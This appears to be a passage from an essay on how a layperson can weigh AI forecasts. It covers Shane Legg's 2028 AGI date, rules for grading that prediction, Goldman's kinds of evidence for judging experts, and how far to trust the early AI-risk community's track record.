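Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis in 2010, has for well over a decade given 2028 as his central date for human-level AI. Kokotajlo told Collier that Legg was among the people who had been most right, because in the 2000s he already expected AGI to arrive in the late 2020s, and he started a company because of it.

That praise is partly premature. Legg deserves credit now for seeing where AI was heading, because in 2010 few scientists thought AGI was a serious possibility within twenty years, and AI has since advanced enormously. He doesn't yet deserve credit for the date. Many people have moved their forecasts toward his, but their agreement doesn't show that the date is right, and some of them may have moved because of him. Unlike Musk, he has kept the same date for years instead of postponing it whenever it became inconvenient.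 He deserves credit for that, but it doesn't make the date more accurate.

Graders should settle now how they will judge Legg's 2028 date for AGI. The rules should say whether 2028 means the start or the end of the year, and which of his definitions of AGI applies, since a machine that can do what a typical person can do is much easier to build than one that matches the best experts. They should also say how late AGI can arrive for the forecast to count as correct. Under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used, an 18-year forecast made in 2010 would succeed if AGI arrived at any time from about 2023 to 2033, whereas under a strict rule it would fail if AGI arrived in 2029.

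It also helps to work out beforehand how much evidence each result would provide. Suppose Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and informed people in 2010 gave it 10%. If it arrives in time, the result will favour his forecast over theirs by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result will favour theirs by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 to 1. He would gain much more credit for being right than he would lose for being wrong, because he took an unpopular position without claiming to be sure. Until the result is known, his date adds nothing to n, though he may deserve a little weight for direction and, on near-term claims, for what he sees at work. When setting the odds, a grader should also remember that he has spent his career trying to make the forecast come true.

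### Judging the argument instead of the person

Track records are only one kind of evidence a layperson can use. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* describes five kinds that a novice has when two experts disagree: the arguments the experts give, the opinions of other experts, the verdicts of those who assess experts (including the bodies that award degrees), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. A person who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

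Anyone can check some AI predictions, just as anyone can check whether a predicted eclipse happened. One example is a prediction that a system will reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by a certain date. Predictions of AGI are less helpful because they can only be checked late and people argue about whether they came true. Goldman's other kinds of evidence then matter more, although each has a weakness. For example, novices can't test technical premises, so they often judge experts by how well they answer objections, but quick answers may show only that someone is good at debating.

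If a listener can fully check an argument, who made it stops mattering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this case in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. An expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to have good reasons for their opinions. Once a listener has examined those reasons, learning that a famous person accepts them adds little or nothing.

Arguments about AI can rarely be checked at every step, so it is sensible to check the steps you can and rely on the person's track record for the rest. Suppose someone predicts that AI will handle 12-hour tasks in a year because it can handle 3-hour tasks now and the length doubles every six months. Anyone can check the data and see that two doublings make 12 hours. Whether the doubling will continue is a matter of judgement, so the predictor's record still counts there.

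Choosing the reference forecast is often the hardest step. Kokotajlo complained to Collier that economists dismiss growth of more than 10% a year as unprecedented, although growth has sped up before and an economist reasoning that way two hundred years ago would have ruled out most of what followed. Collier replied that at nearly any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that no Industrial Revolution was about to happen. Both are right, so they disagree about which period of the past the present resembles. The same track record leads to very different conclusions with a reference of 1% than with one of 10%, and no formula for weighing people can determine which to use.

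People also overestimate how well they have checked an argument. A fluent case for AGI by 2028 can seem complete to someone who has never heard the best reply. Anyone who can't state that reply and explain what is wrong with it is still relying on the forecaster's authority, so the formula for w applies.

### Trusting the people who were early

Many people now forecasting AI belong to a loose community that took advanced AI seriously long before most institutions did. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, argues for trusting them more. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He was alarmed to find them discussing AI more than global poverty, and he wrote a critical article. The people he met there included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality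 of its model Claude. He now thinks he was plainly wrong to dismiss them.

Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, governments, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would be preparing for it. He concludes that these groups were worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in trying. He also cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the same circle, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate and erred mostly by underestimating revenue. Another of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. It was on course for $650–700 billion.

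This is a good argument against ignoring the community, and Matthews doesn't claim much more than that. He remains extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow 30% a year, but he now listens to them, whereas he would once have dismissed them outright. He works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, so he isn't a neutral judge of that community.

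The case for going further and adopting the group's conclusions is weaker. In 2015, its members shared an openness to the idea that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. This minority view proved right, but it was only one view. A thousand people who read the same essays and persuaded one another supply little more evidence than a few who reached the view separately. Goldman made the same point about a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing if they would have believed whatever he told them. If the correlation between members is 0.5, the whole community can never provide more evidence than two independent forecasters.

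Selection is a problem here too, because other groups of futurists also expected radical change and most of them are less well remembered. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, technological optimists from the 1990s, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. Some people in the successful group were also too bold. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now, though he thinks they are far outnumbered by those who dismissed it for years as science fiction.

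Anyone who wanted to defer to the group would also have to decide whom to follow, because its members disagree about how dangerous AI is, when AGI will come and whether to build it at all. Recognizing AI's importance early doesn't settle any of those questions. In the 2022 tournament, how accurately people predicted the near future had almost no relation to their estimates of the long-term danger.

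Early sceptics can also be worth hearing. Someone who was wrong in 2015 and corrected the mistake quickly may now be a better guide than someone who was right then and has not changed a forecast since. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how he changed his mind sharply during the pandemic, when he saw evidence that generative AI was about to take off. He didn't look for reasons why his earlier scepticism had been right, and he then took a temporary post at OpenAI.
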